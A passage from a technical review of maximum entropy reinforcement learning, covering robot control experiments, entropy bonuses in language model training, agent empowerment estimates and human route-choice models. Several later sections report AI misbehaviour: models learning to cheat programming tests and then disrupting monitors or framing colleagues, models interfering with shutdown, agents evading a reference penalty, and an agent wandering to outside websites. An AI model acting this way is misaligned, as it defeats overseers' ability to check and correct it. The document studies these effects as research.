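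### A vehicle, a quadrotor and a quadruped

Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic at α = 0.2 with PPO on three simulated control tasks, training each algorithm with five random seeds. The tasks were to steer a fast vehicle onto a curved track and keep it there, fly a quadrotor along a simple path by setting the speed of each rotor, and make a four-legged robot walk by controlling its eight joints. Unlike the four-legged robot that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained without reward, this one had to travel to earn reward.

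Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO on all three tasks. It always failed on the quadrotor, but it learned quickly in a simplified version where the agent controlled only thrust and pitch.

To test whether entropy was responsible, the researchers trained a second value network on the same experience but without the future entropy bonuses, then compared the two networks at critical moments. When the vehicle is about to leave the track, the network with entropy gives high values to a broad region of actions, and the agent steers further off course. The network without entropy gives high values only to a small region where the vehicle brakes and turns back, as PPO also learned to do. In a similar moment for the quadrotor, soft actor-critic applies little upward thrust and loses height, while the values without entropy are higher for more thrust, which is what PPO applies.

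Both networks evaluate the same policy, so the difference between them comes from the entropy the agent expects to collect later. Much of that entropy comes from states it can't recover from, where every action is about equally bad. This is good evidence for the mechanism at the moments shown, but it doesn't show how much of the total gap to PPO those moments explain.

A better test is to remove the bonus only where it misleads the agent. The modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt, samples several actions in each state and compares their values from the two networks. If the values differ too much, it updates the policy with the ones that exclude entropy. The table gives average scores, where higher is better, and their standard deviations. Hopper is a one-legged robot that has to hop forward.

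| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |

The improvement is clear for the quadrotor, but for the vehicle it is only about as large as the two algorithms' standard deviations. The same correction also improved soft Q-learning, another maximum entropy algorithm, on both tasks, so the problem isn't limited to soft actor-critic. Automatically adjusting a single temperature for all states helped with the vehicle but not with the quadrotor, and still didn't beat PPO.

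Zhang and colleagues don't propose SAC-AdaEnt for practical use, because comparing values across a whole action range is unrealistic when there are many motors. Their measure of difference is also crude, because they use the cosine similarity between the two lists of values, which depends heavily on how far the values are from zero. If one network values two actions at −100 and −101 and the other values them at −101 and −100, the networks rank the actions in opposite order, yet the similarity is 0.99995.

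### Tasks where the bonus helped

On the other three tasks, soft actor-critic clearly beat PPO. In the simplest, an agent has to reach a goal behind a wall. It earns reward for getting closer, so moving straight ahead pays off until it reaches the wall. The PPO agent settled in front of the wall, and its policy became less random, which made it even less likely to discover the way around. The entropy bonus kept the soft actor-critic agent trying other moves, and it found the ends of the wall.

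Similarly, in Hopper, soft actor-critic made the robot lean forward at one point in training, although the values without entropy favored a more stable pose. The risky lean led to faster hopping. On the third task, where a two-link arm has to swing up and balance, PPO again stopped exploring too early.

In these tasks, a mistaken preference did little lasting damage because the agent could try something else and learn from it. A vehicle that has left the track can't do this before the episode ends. The bonus therefore helps when it leads the agent to discover better actions, but hurts when it makes the agent value a state that leaves it no good options.

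### Other reasons for the failures

Yu and colleagues found that the entropy bonus hurt performance even in tasks that never end, where an agent gains nothing by stalling. They trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects. Soft actor-critic did much worse at pushing and picking up than SACLite, their variant that keeps the current choice random but ignores future entropy. They suggest two causes. The average bonus changes during training, so the value estimates must follow a moving target, and the bonus also obscures the task reward. SACZero, which keeps the average bonus at zero, removes only the moving target. It matched SACLite at pushing but not at sliding or picking up, so both causes seem to matter. The three algorithms performed about equally well on four standard locomotion tasks.

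Implementation problems can also cause failures. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained seven simulated legged robots to walk over rough ground and attributed soft actor-critic's earlier failures largely to such problems. The software often declared action ranges far wider than the joints could use, which made the first random actions too extreme. It also treated time limits as failures, and information about rewards spread too slowly through the value estimates. With these problems fixed, soft actor-critic matched PPO on the four-legged robots and surpassed it on the humanoids, using reward functions others had designed for PPO, though it still needed more computing time.

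*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of soft actor-critic that uses larger networks, updates them less often and limits the growth of errors in the value estimates. It outperformed PPO across more than 60 tasks, with the largest gains on humanoids and robot hands. In four of these tasks, varying the policy's target randomness from a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.25 barely changed the final scores.

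So a maximum entropy algorithm can control complicated machines precisely. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the temperature can be much lower than in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Sabatini and colleagues start at α = 0.001 and adjust it automatically, as does *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, which reports that a high starting temperature sometimes made training unstable. For a robot with twelve joints, making every joint ten times more precise reduces the entropy bonus by 12 × 2.30 × α per step, which is 5.5 at α = 0.2 and 0.028 at α = 0.001. Sabatini and colleagues still say it "remains an open question" when entropy-driven exploration helps and when it hurts.

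### Robustness and spare routes

The preference for the bad state in the small example can be correct. Suppose the agent's controls are faulty, and its second number comes out at random with probability p. The good state is then worth 1 − 18.9p on average, which is less than −1 if p is above about 10.6%. An engineer who expected faults that often would want the agent to choose the bad state.

However, the soft value is only a rough guide to this risk. If a wrong number in the good state lost 5 instead of 20, the state's soft value would rise only from −0.61 to −0.59, because the agent expects to avoid almost all wrong numbers. But the fault rate at which the bad state becomes the better choice would rise from 10.6% to 37%.

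Eysenbach and Levine's proof of a minimum reward under limited changes to the environment is consistent with the traps, because a policy can have a guaranteed minimum and still earn much less than the best policy in an undisturbed environment. The pessimistic reward function that the proof requires also gives entropy more weight relative to reward. For a task of T steps, it replaces the reward r with (log r)/T plus the entropy of the next state, so reward counts over the whole task only as an average of log r, while the entropy of the agent's choices adds up at every step. The proof also requires positive rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to the small example.

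In their experiments, maximum entropy training made the agent more robust to disturbances. In one, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst way to move the hole. The ordinary and maximum entropy policies both handled small shifts, but only the maximum entropy policy still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimeters. Neither handled larger shifts. In another test, the researchers knocked a puck aside while the arm was pushing it, and only the policy with the highest temperature withstood large knocks.

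A maximum entropy agent can also act precisely where it needs to. In a navigation task with penalty zones near the start, the agent's policy had low entropy beside the zones and became more random past them. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary policy helped it get around a new obstacle, but also sent it into the penalty zones.

The options that help here are different ways to reach the same goal. The arm can push the puck to its goal along many routes, just as the delivery robot has 28 routes to one customer. Having more routes doesn't necessarily let an agent reach more outcomes or serve more goals. Spare routes can still matter for oversight, because a policy that gets around an unexpected obstacle might also get around a person's attempt to stop it, though the experiments didn't test this.

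An agent may not have to value future options to become robust. Yu and colleagues repeated the navigation test with SACLite, which doesn't value them. When they added an L-shaped obstacle after training, SACLite averaged 9.68 over 500 episodes and soft actor-critic averaged 9.46. The best possible score without the obstacle was about 10.3. In this task, robustness seems to have come from practicing with random actions rather than from seeking states with many good actions. This is only one simple task, but if the result holds more widely, designers could keep much of the robustness without the preference for such states.

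Raising the temperature doesn't improve robustness indefinitely. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) tested hopper policies against disturbances of increasing strength. At a medium strength, a policy trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.31, one trained at α = 0.4 scored 0.67, and one trained at α = 0.5 scored 0.54, with a wide spread around each score. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added noise to what the agent observed in two simulated systems. Raising the entropy bonus to an intermediate level helped in both, but raising it further helped in one and hurt in the other.

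Less random behavior can be robust too. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) trained policies to behave predictably and tested them on six locomotion tasks. These policies withstood noise in their actions better than policies from earlier methods. A predictable policy has fewer spare routes but may also have less that can go wrong. Which approach is more robust probably depends on the disturbance. Spare routes help most when something blocks the usual one, whereas steady, simple movements may be enough when every movement is slightly off.

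## Language models trained with entropy bonuses or reference penalties

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *TreeBoN* (2024) treats this as a Markov decision process: the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities for that token. Each action adds the chosen token to the text, so it has only one possible result. The available actions at every step are the whole vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more. The model can still affect how long its answer runs, because one of the tokens ends it.

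### The value of an unfinished answer

Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, work out the soft value under a reference penalty for programming problems, where an answer earns 0 if it passes all the tests and −1 if it fails. Let p be the probability that the reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, would complete a partial answer correctly. The soft value of the partial answer is then

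V = α log( p + (1 − p) exp(−1/α) ),

which is very close to α log p at low temperatures, unless p is tiny. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by roughly the factor by which that token raises p. At α = 0.1, a token that raises the chance of success from 1% to 50% becomes about 50 times as probable.

Suppose the reference model would succeed 60% of the time after one opening and 20% of the time after another. The openings' soft values are −0.05 and −0.16, so training triples the odds of the first opening over the second. This would be true even if the first opening had ten correct completions and the second had a million, just as the number of equally good exits made no difference to the robot under this penalty.

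*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out that this optimum preserves the reference model's odds between equally correct answers. If the reference model is nine times as likely to produce one correct proof as another, so is the optimal policy. Actual training often narrows the range of answers further, because the learning algorithm keeps reinforcing whatever the model already produces most.

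### Longer answers and random tokens

An entropy bonus gives every string of tokens the same starting weight, including gibberish. With 50,000 tokens, a uniformly random choice has an entropy of 10.8 nats. If only one token is correct and earns a reward 1 higher than the others, an agent at α = 0.1 picks it 31% of the time.

Each further token can also earn an entropy bonus. Suppose a short, precise answer earns a reward of 1, rambling earns 0, and answers can run to 8,000 tokens. Random text of that length has 86,600 nats of entropy, so rambling is the exact optimum whenever the bonus's weight, α, is above about 0.000012. Under a reference penalty, a further token earns no bonus.

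Developers often apply the bonus in a way that removes this incentive. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) divides the total entropy by the length of the answer. *TRE* (2026) adds entropy to the training loss at each step, so the model isn't rewarded for choices that lead to more randomness later. The same is true of the SACLite variant for robots.

Researchers have observed longer answers, though mostly with a related technique that gives extra credit to tokens chosen at uncertain points. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), answers under ordinary reinforcement learning grew longer for about 1,000 training steps and then shortened slightly. With the extra credit, they kept growing and became longer than with a plain entropy bonus. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) reports that a model trained this way sometimes wrote answers of the maximum length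 for problems it still failed to solve.

*PEAR* (2025) found that answers with higher average entropy were longer across several families of reasoning models. Hard questions could cause both the higher entropy and the extra length. Rewarding *low* entropy can also produce very long answers. In one run from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a model ended up writing about 8,174 tokens per answer with almost no entropy. Length alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is collecting an entropy bonus.

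There is better evidence that the bonus can make text too random. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* reports that entropy exploded after 40 training steps in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a bonus coefficient of 0.005, but not with 0.001. *TRE* found that a mild bonus helped when answers had to be short but did harm as the allowed length grew. This is probably because, as *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues, the pressure toward irrelevant tokens accumulates at every position, so it grows with the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes computing the bonus over a smaller set of tokens.

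Choosing tokens more randomly doesn't necessarily give a model more distinct options, because it may only be choosing between synonyms. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that token entropy didn't capture how many new problems a model solved with extra attempts or how many different strategies it used.

### Entropy bonuses in training on human preferences

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compares an entropy bonus with a reference penalty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Training can overoptimize the predicted reward, which then rises while the answers get worse.

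Two Pythia models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, were trained to summarize posts. GPT-4o-mini then compared their summaries with reference summaries. The win rate is the share of the models' summaries that it preferred to the references. The 1-billion-parameter model started with a win rate of 30–35%.

| Model | Objective | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimization at every coefficient |
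| 1 billion | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | Win rate of 50–55% in stable runs |
| 1 billion | No bonus or penalty | 10⁻⁷ | Win rate of about 50% |
| 2.8 billion | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | No run beat the starting model |
| 2.8 billion | Reference penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong results |

The smaller model improved about as much without the entropy bonus, so most of the improvement probably came from the low learning rate. With the bonus, the KL divergence from the starting model grew almost linearly. It reached nearly the same level in both models, but only the larger one collapsed. With a well-chosen reference penalty, the divergence grew only slowly after the early improvement. However, the penalty coefficient needed careful tuning, and a run with a poorly chosen one also overoptimized.

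Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes overoptimization worse, because entropy rose in the runs that went wrong and fell in the good ones. The causation could also run the other way, since text that has drifted away from ordinary language may be less predictable. Their test of rewarding low entropy instead is more informative. The smaller model then avoided overoptimization even at the learning rate where the entropy bonus had always failed, though the larger model remained unstable.

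The experiment used an entropy bonus divided by the length of the summary, so it can't show whether a bonus for every token produces longer answers. It does show that an entropy bonus is a poor substitute for a reference penalty. A reward model is most reliable on text like its training data, and a reference penalty discourages the language model from straying from such text. An entropy bonus has no such effect, because it doesn't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text.

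The protection from a reference also has limits. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show how an agent could evade the penalty when the reference predicts a trusted person. Their reference is a weighted mixture of all the programs that might describe the person. For every program in it, the mixture also contains one that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then maximizes reward. If the change takes 100 extra bits of code, the altered program has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the original. Following it after the event therefore adds at most 69 nats of divergence in total, however long the agent continues. At α = 0.01, this adds at most 0.69 to the penalty. Real language models are not ideal mixtures, but they found that Mixtral-8x7B also tended not to rule out simple behaviors, and that an agent trained with a penalty toward it exploited this.

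### Measuring the empowerment of language model agents

Token entropy does not measure what a model can do with a browser or software tools. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) measure the mutual information between an agent's next action and the state a random number of steps later. An action is a whole command, such as clicking a link. They call the result effective empowerment because they use the agent's own policy instead of the best possible one. It can't exceed the entropy of the agent's actions, so an agent that always did the same thing in a given state would score zero. The researchers vary the agents' goals to draw out different behavior.

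The estimator, EELMA, turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers. It learns to pick out the true later observation from among observations from other runs, first using only the current observation and then using the action as well. The average difference between the scores on these two tasks estimates how much knowing the action helps predict the future.

In two small games, moving around a grid with boxes and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates ranked states much as exact calculation did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The estimates were less accurate when the observations were reworded. In one comparison for the Tower of Hanoi, the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, though the true value was 0.295.

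Empowerment was high in states where the agent had an open route or could push boxes aside, and in states where the puzzle's disks were spread over several rods. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced empowerment on the grid from 0.19 to 0.01 bits and also lowered reward.

Song and colleagues then tested four models on four simulated websites. Empowerment rose with task reward on three of the sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but not on the shopping site, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation with task reward was 0.39 for empowerment and 0.09 for action entropy.

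In a customer-service test with three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, larger models had more empowerment and earned more reward on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where every model nearly always failed, the smallest models scored highest on empowerment. They invented invalid commands that produced varied error messages, which the estimator counted as influence.

The case closest to power-seeking involved an administration site where the agent had to find a username and password to log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for entering valid credentials and −0.094 bits for entering invalid ones. True empowerment is never negative, so the negative value is an estimation error. Logging in gave the agent control over much more of the site, and the estimator detected this without a reward signal.

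However, the task required the agent to log in, and its instructions said where to find the credentials. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment need not mean power-seeking. They suggest using the measure to flag actions that deserve a closer look. This would also flag some confused behavior. In 43 of 106 Reddit tasks, one Qwen model left the test sites for outside addresses, mostly the real Reddit, which raised its empowerment score.

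They also adapt a theorem that connects empowerment with average performance over random goals. It assumes the agent can reach every state and chooses action sequences by a softmax rule. As the discount factor approaches 1, the square root of empowerment is at most J/(eα), where e ≈ 2.72 and J is the expected total of reward and entropy bonus. High empowerment therefore guarantees a high soft value on average, but part of that value may come from randomness rather than success at the goals.

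### Tests of power-seeking under different coefficients

No published experiment appears to have varied the entropy or reference coefficient in a language model's training and then measured whether the model gathers resources or avoids shutdown. The nearest test is in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers trained four models on programming problems with tests that a model could cheat. They described the cheats to the models and asked them not to use them. They set the reference coefficient to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. The models learned to cheat under most settings, and the researchers then checked for other misconduct, such as disrupting a monitor or framing a colleague.

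| Olmo 7B | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment score | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Disrupting a monitor | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Framing a colleague | 18.0% | 18.0% |

These figures contain no evidence that the penalty helped, but they come from a list of the most misaligned runs, with one run per setting. In a follow-up with several runs, UK AISI, where the three researchers work, found about three times as much misalignment in models whose written reasoning openly described the cheating. These included models trained with a penalty and an added reward for such openness.

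*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a finding by Perez and colleagues that models expressed a greater preference for avoiding shutdown after more RLHF training. That comparison varied the amount of training, not the coefficient on an entropy bonus or reference penalty. The paper also describes tests in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The goal of finishing the task would be enough to explain this interference, even without an entropy bonus.

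### From small worlds to language models

The agents in the four rooms looked for food to avoid being left with only one available action, but a language model has the same vocabulary whether or not it gains administrator access. Access would raise its entropy bonus only if it made more tokens near-optimal, and passwords and precise commands leave almost no choice of tokens. A bonus for token entropy therefore gives a model little direct reason to seek access, although a reward for empowerment would give it one.

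The shutdown example applies more directly to the token that ends an answer, if the bonus counts toward future reward and the developer doesn't divide it by the answer's length. It would apply to a person switching the model off only if training included long tasks that a shutdown could cut short.

The formulas also describe a model that has fully optimized its objective. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train that far, so a model may stay close to its starting point even without a penalty. A direct test would require training copies of one model, differing only in the coefficient, on long tasks that a person sometimes interrupts.

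## Route and menu choices made by people

Since the 1980s, economists have used the soft value to describe people, who get no reward for acting at random. For example, a driver might usually take the bridge to work but sometimes take the tunnel. Economists usually assume that the driver always takes the better route but knows things the analyst doesn't, such as an errand near the tunnel that day. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the resulting model, dynamic logit. Each action has an ordinary reward plus a private shock, and the person takes the action with the highest total, including future rewards. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are again softmax from the analyst's point of view, and the soft Bellman equation holds.

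In this model of human choice, the entropy term measures rewards that the analyst failed to observe, whereas in a maximum entropy agent it is a direct preference for randomizing. When a person takes action a, the private shock to that action averages −α log π(a). If a driver takes the tunnel on 1% of days, the tunnel's shock averages 4.6α on those days, while the bridge's shock averages close to zero on the days the driver takes the bridge. Averaged over all the person's choices, the shock to the chosen action is αH(π), which equals the entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person would care about the entropy of their own choices.

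Observed choices can't show which account is right. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) shows that both problems have the same action values and choice probabilities when they share a reward function and discount factor.

Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström (2013) applied the idea to road networks. In their recursive logit model, a driver picks one road link after another until reaching the destination, which is an end state. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) describes recursive logit as a special case of dynamic logit. The model has the large advantage that the analyst doesn't have to list the possible routes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) points out that real networks contain enormous numbers of overlapping routes, and that nobody observes which ones a traveler considered.

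### A taste for larger menus

Every option adds a positive term to the log-sum-exp, so dynamic logit implies that people always welcome another option, however bad. Kreps (1979) had studied such a "preference for flexibility" in a more general form. This preference makes sense for someone who doesn't yet know what they will want. But people also find choosing tiring and sometimes pick the wrong thing. In *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) say they would themselves sometimes prefer a menu with one great option to the same menu with several awful options added.

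They add a parameter κ for this. With the temperature fixed at 1, the value of a menu A with |A| options becomes

V(A) = log Σ exp(Q(a)) − κ log |A|.

The menu's value is the soft value under an entropy bonus when κ = 0, and under a uniform reference penalty when κ = 1. Values of κ in between mix the two. Because κ scales a penalty on the menu as a whole, it doesn't affect which option a person picks from that menu. An analyst can therefore estimate κ only from choices that lead to different menus.

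Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that a person with n options welcomes a new one exactly when they would choose it from the enlarged menu with a probability above

1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ.

| κ | Required probability, one existing option | Required probability, nine existing options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 19% |

At κ = 1, a person accepts a new option only if they would choose it more often than if all the options were equally likely. With one existing option, a person with κ = 0.5 accepts a new one worth up to 0.88 less than it, and a person with κ = 2 accepts only one worth at least 1.10 more.

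In one example, a student chooses between a job now and college, which leads to a choice of two jobs later. If all the jobs are equally good, college costs nothing extra and the student discounts the future only slightly, the probability of choosing college is about 2/3 at κ = 0, 1/2 at κ = 1 and 1/3 at κ = 2. One might measure κ from choices such as whether to subscribe to a magazine or decide on each issue separately. A reader who would skip 20% of issues when deciding separately, and who gets no discount for subscribing, leans toward subscribing only if κ is above 0.32.

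The parameter κ also affects when a person wants to decide. A chooser with κ = 0 prefers to decide early, even though "keeping options open" suggests waiting. Suppose an agent will receive one of ten equally good prizes in ten steps and has nothing else to choose in the meantime. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent chooses now, because that gives an entropy bonus of 2.30, while choosing at the last moment gives the same bonus discounted to 0.80. The entropy bonus rewards the act of choosing, so an impatient agent has a reason to use up its options if no others will replace them.

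A person with κ of 1 or more finds choosing a burden and puts it off. No value of κ makes a person prefer both larger menus and later decisions in every case, though many economists find it natural to want both. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how common each combination of these preferences is.

### Three routes that share a road

Suppose a driver has three equally good routes. Two share a road until just before the destination, and the third is separate. A logit model gives each route a probability of 1/3, so it predicts that two thirds of drivers will take the shared road. Knies, Lorca and Melo (2021), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, consider 1/2 for the separate route and 1/4 for each of the others more sensible. The two overlapping routes are nearly the same, and a traffic jam on the shared road would affect both. The logit model does not account for this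 overlap because it adds an independent random shock to the utility of each complete route. An entropy bonus has the same flaw, since it treats duplicate actions as separate options.

The κ penalty changes the split because the shared road leads to a junction with two exits. The probability of the separate road becomes

1/(1 + 2^(1−κ)),

which is 1/3 at κ = 0, 1/2 at κ = 1 and 2/3 at κ = 2. So κ = 1 gives the sensible answer here. But the penalty depends only on the number of exits, not on how much road the routes share. If they split after the first hundred meters, there are practically three separate routes and 1/3 each would be about right, yet κ = 1 still gives the separate road half the drivers.

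In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested online how people choose between such routes. Some participants saw two equally short routes around an obstacle on a grid, one on each side, and 47.5% chose the left one. Other participants saw the same two routes plus two more that resembled the one on the right. If people chose in proportion to exp(reward), 23% of this group would have gone left, but 41% did.

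The researchers' own model, LESS, divides each route's weight by the number of similar routes, with near matches counting in part. It predicted no change from 47.5%. The data were statistically compatible with that prediction, but the second group had only 37 people, so they are also compatible with a moderate pull toward the side with more routes. If the right-hand routes are treated as a menu of three, κ ≈ 0.76 would reproduce the 41%.

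### Drivers in Borlänge

Knies and colleagues estimated κ from the GPS traces of cars in Borlänge, Sweden. The data cover 1,832 trips over two years, on a network of 3,077 junctions and 7,459 links. Their basic model explains routes by travel time and a fixed penalty per link. They then added κ, Link Size, or both. Link Size is an existing correction that uses the expected traffic on each link to measure how much routes overlap.

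| Model | Estimate of κ | Misfit (lower is better) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | none | 5.648 | 49 seconds |
| With κ | 0.20 | 5.627 | 86 seconds |
| With Link Size | none | 4.874 | 62 minutes |
| With both | 0.62 | 4.978 | 86 minutes |
| With both and an interaction | 0.48 | 4.957 | 89 minutes |

All three estimates are several standard errors above zero, and Knies and colleagues conclude that drivers are averse to choice. Taken at face value, the estimates put drivers between the entropy bonus and the uniform reference penalty, so drivers would still welcome many new roads. At a junction with one exit, a driver with κ = 0.20 would welcome a second exit if they expected to use it at least 13% of the time. For a driver with κ = 0.62, the threshold is 35%.

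The evidence is weaker than it looks from the standard errors. Adding κ alone barely improved the fit, while Link Size improved it more than thirty times as much. The model with both corrections reduces to the Link Size model when κ = 0, so its best fit must be at least as good, but the fit obtained was worse. The fitting procedure probably stopped before reaching the best values, which makes the two larger estimates doubtful.

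Knies and colleagues also fitted the models to 80% of the trips and tested them on the rest, using twenty random splits. All three single models (basic, κ and Link Size) did about equally well in these tests. This favors κ, which is far quicker to compute, but it is hard to reconcile with Link Size's large advantage on the full data, because one extra coefficient can hardly overfit 1,832 trips.

It is also unclear what κ measures. A link in this network leads to 2.9 others on average, so κ = 0.20 adds a cost of about 0.2 per link. Adding κ to the model lowered the fixed cost per link by about the same amount, from 1.16 to 0.94, so most of the penalty replaced a cost already in the model. The new finding is that drivers avoid large junctions slightly more than small ones, perhaps because large junctions are slow or involve awkward turns. Earlier studies of the same trips included turn angles,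 which Knies and colleagues left out for simplicity.

These explanations are mathematically indistinguishable. A driver with κ = 0.20 behaves exactly like one with κ = 0 who dislikes each link in proportion to the logarithm of the number of exits at its end. A positive κ may also compensate for the assumption that overlapping routes have independent shocks, in which case it isn't evidence about whether people like having choices.

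### Why the estimates don't carry over to trained agents

These results suggest that people lean toward the side with more options less than an entropy bonus would imply. They are little evidence of what a trained agent will do, because the designer of a maximum entropy agent chooses the bonus and its temperature and doesn't need to infer them from data on drivers in Sweden. An agent trained with a full entropy bonus has an incentive that corresponds to κ = 0, whatever the right value is for people.

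Human choices matter more when an agent learns its reward from them. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward function that would explain a person's observed behavior, often by assuming that the person follows the softmax policy of a maximum entropy agent. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application they know of, in which researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model's recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

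If an analyst infers a reward from people's choices using the wrong model of choice, the inferred reward will be wrong too. Suppose drivers split 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 over the three routes because they regard the overlapping pair as one route. An analyst who assumes κ = 0 and a temperature of 1 will conclude that the separate road is worth log 2 = 0.69 more than the others, although the drivers value all three equally. A robot that maximizes this reward will always take the separate road, even when it is up to 0.69 worse. With ten overlapping routes instead of two, the error would be log 10 = 2.30. By assuming that people enjoy large menus, the analyst undervalues the options in them.

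A robot that uses the same softmax rule at the same temperature would split its trips exactly as the drivers do, so the mistake would stay hidden until the network changed. If one of the two overlapping branches closes, the drivers should divide evenly between the two remaining routes, but the robot will take the separate road two thirds of the time.

Better data on the same network wouldn't solve this. Rawat and Rust show that the reward log π(a|s), which just restates how often people take each action, always fits the observed behavior perfectly. More generally, adding γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to the reward, for any function h of the state, leaves behavior unchanged as long as the transition rule stays the same. Under a different transition rule, these rewards can lead to different behavior. Tran and colleagues make the same point about transport planning, where a model that reproduces today's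 routes may still wrongly predict the effect of a toll or a closed road.

In simulations where the true reward was known, Bobu and colleagues inferred it more accurately with LESS, a model of people that corrects for similar options, than with the standard softmax model. But this correction does not remove other errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that no model of people as noisy maximizers covers all the ways they fail to act optimally.

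Watching people in more than one environment also helps. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that an agent's behavior under two sufficiently different transition rules determines its reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the analyst has the right model of choice, but a second environment can also expose a wrong one. In the three-route example, the analyst would only have to watch what drivers do when one branch is closed.
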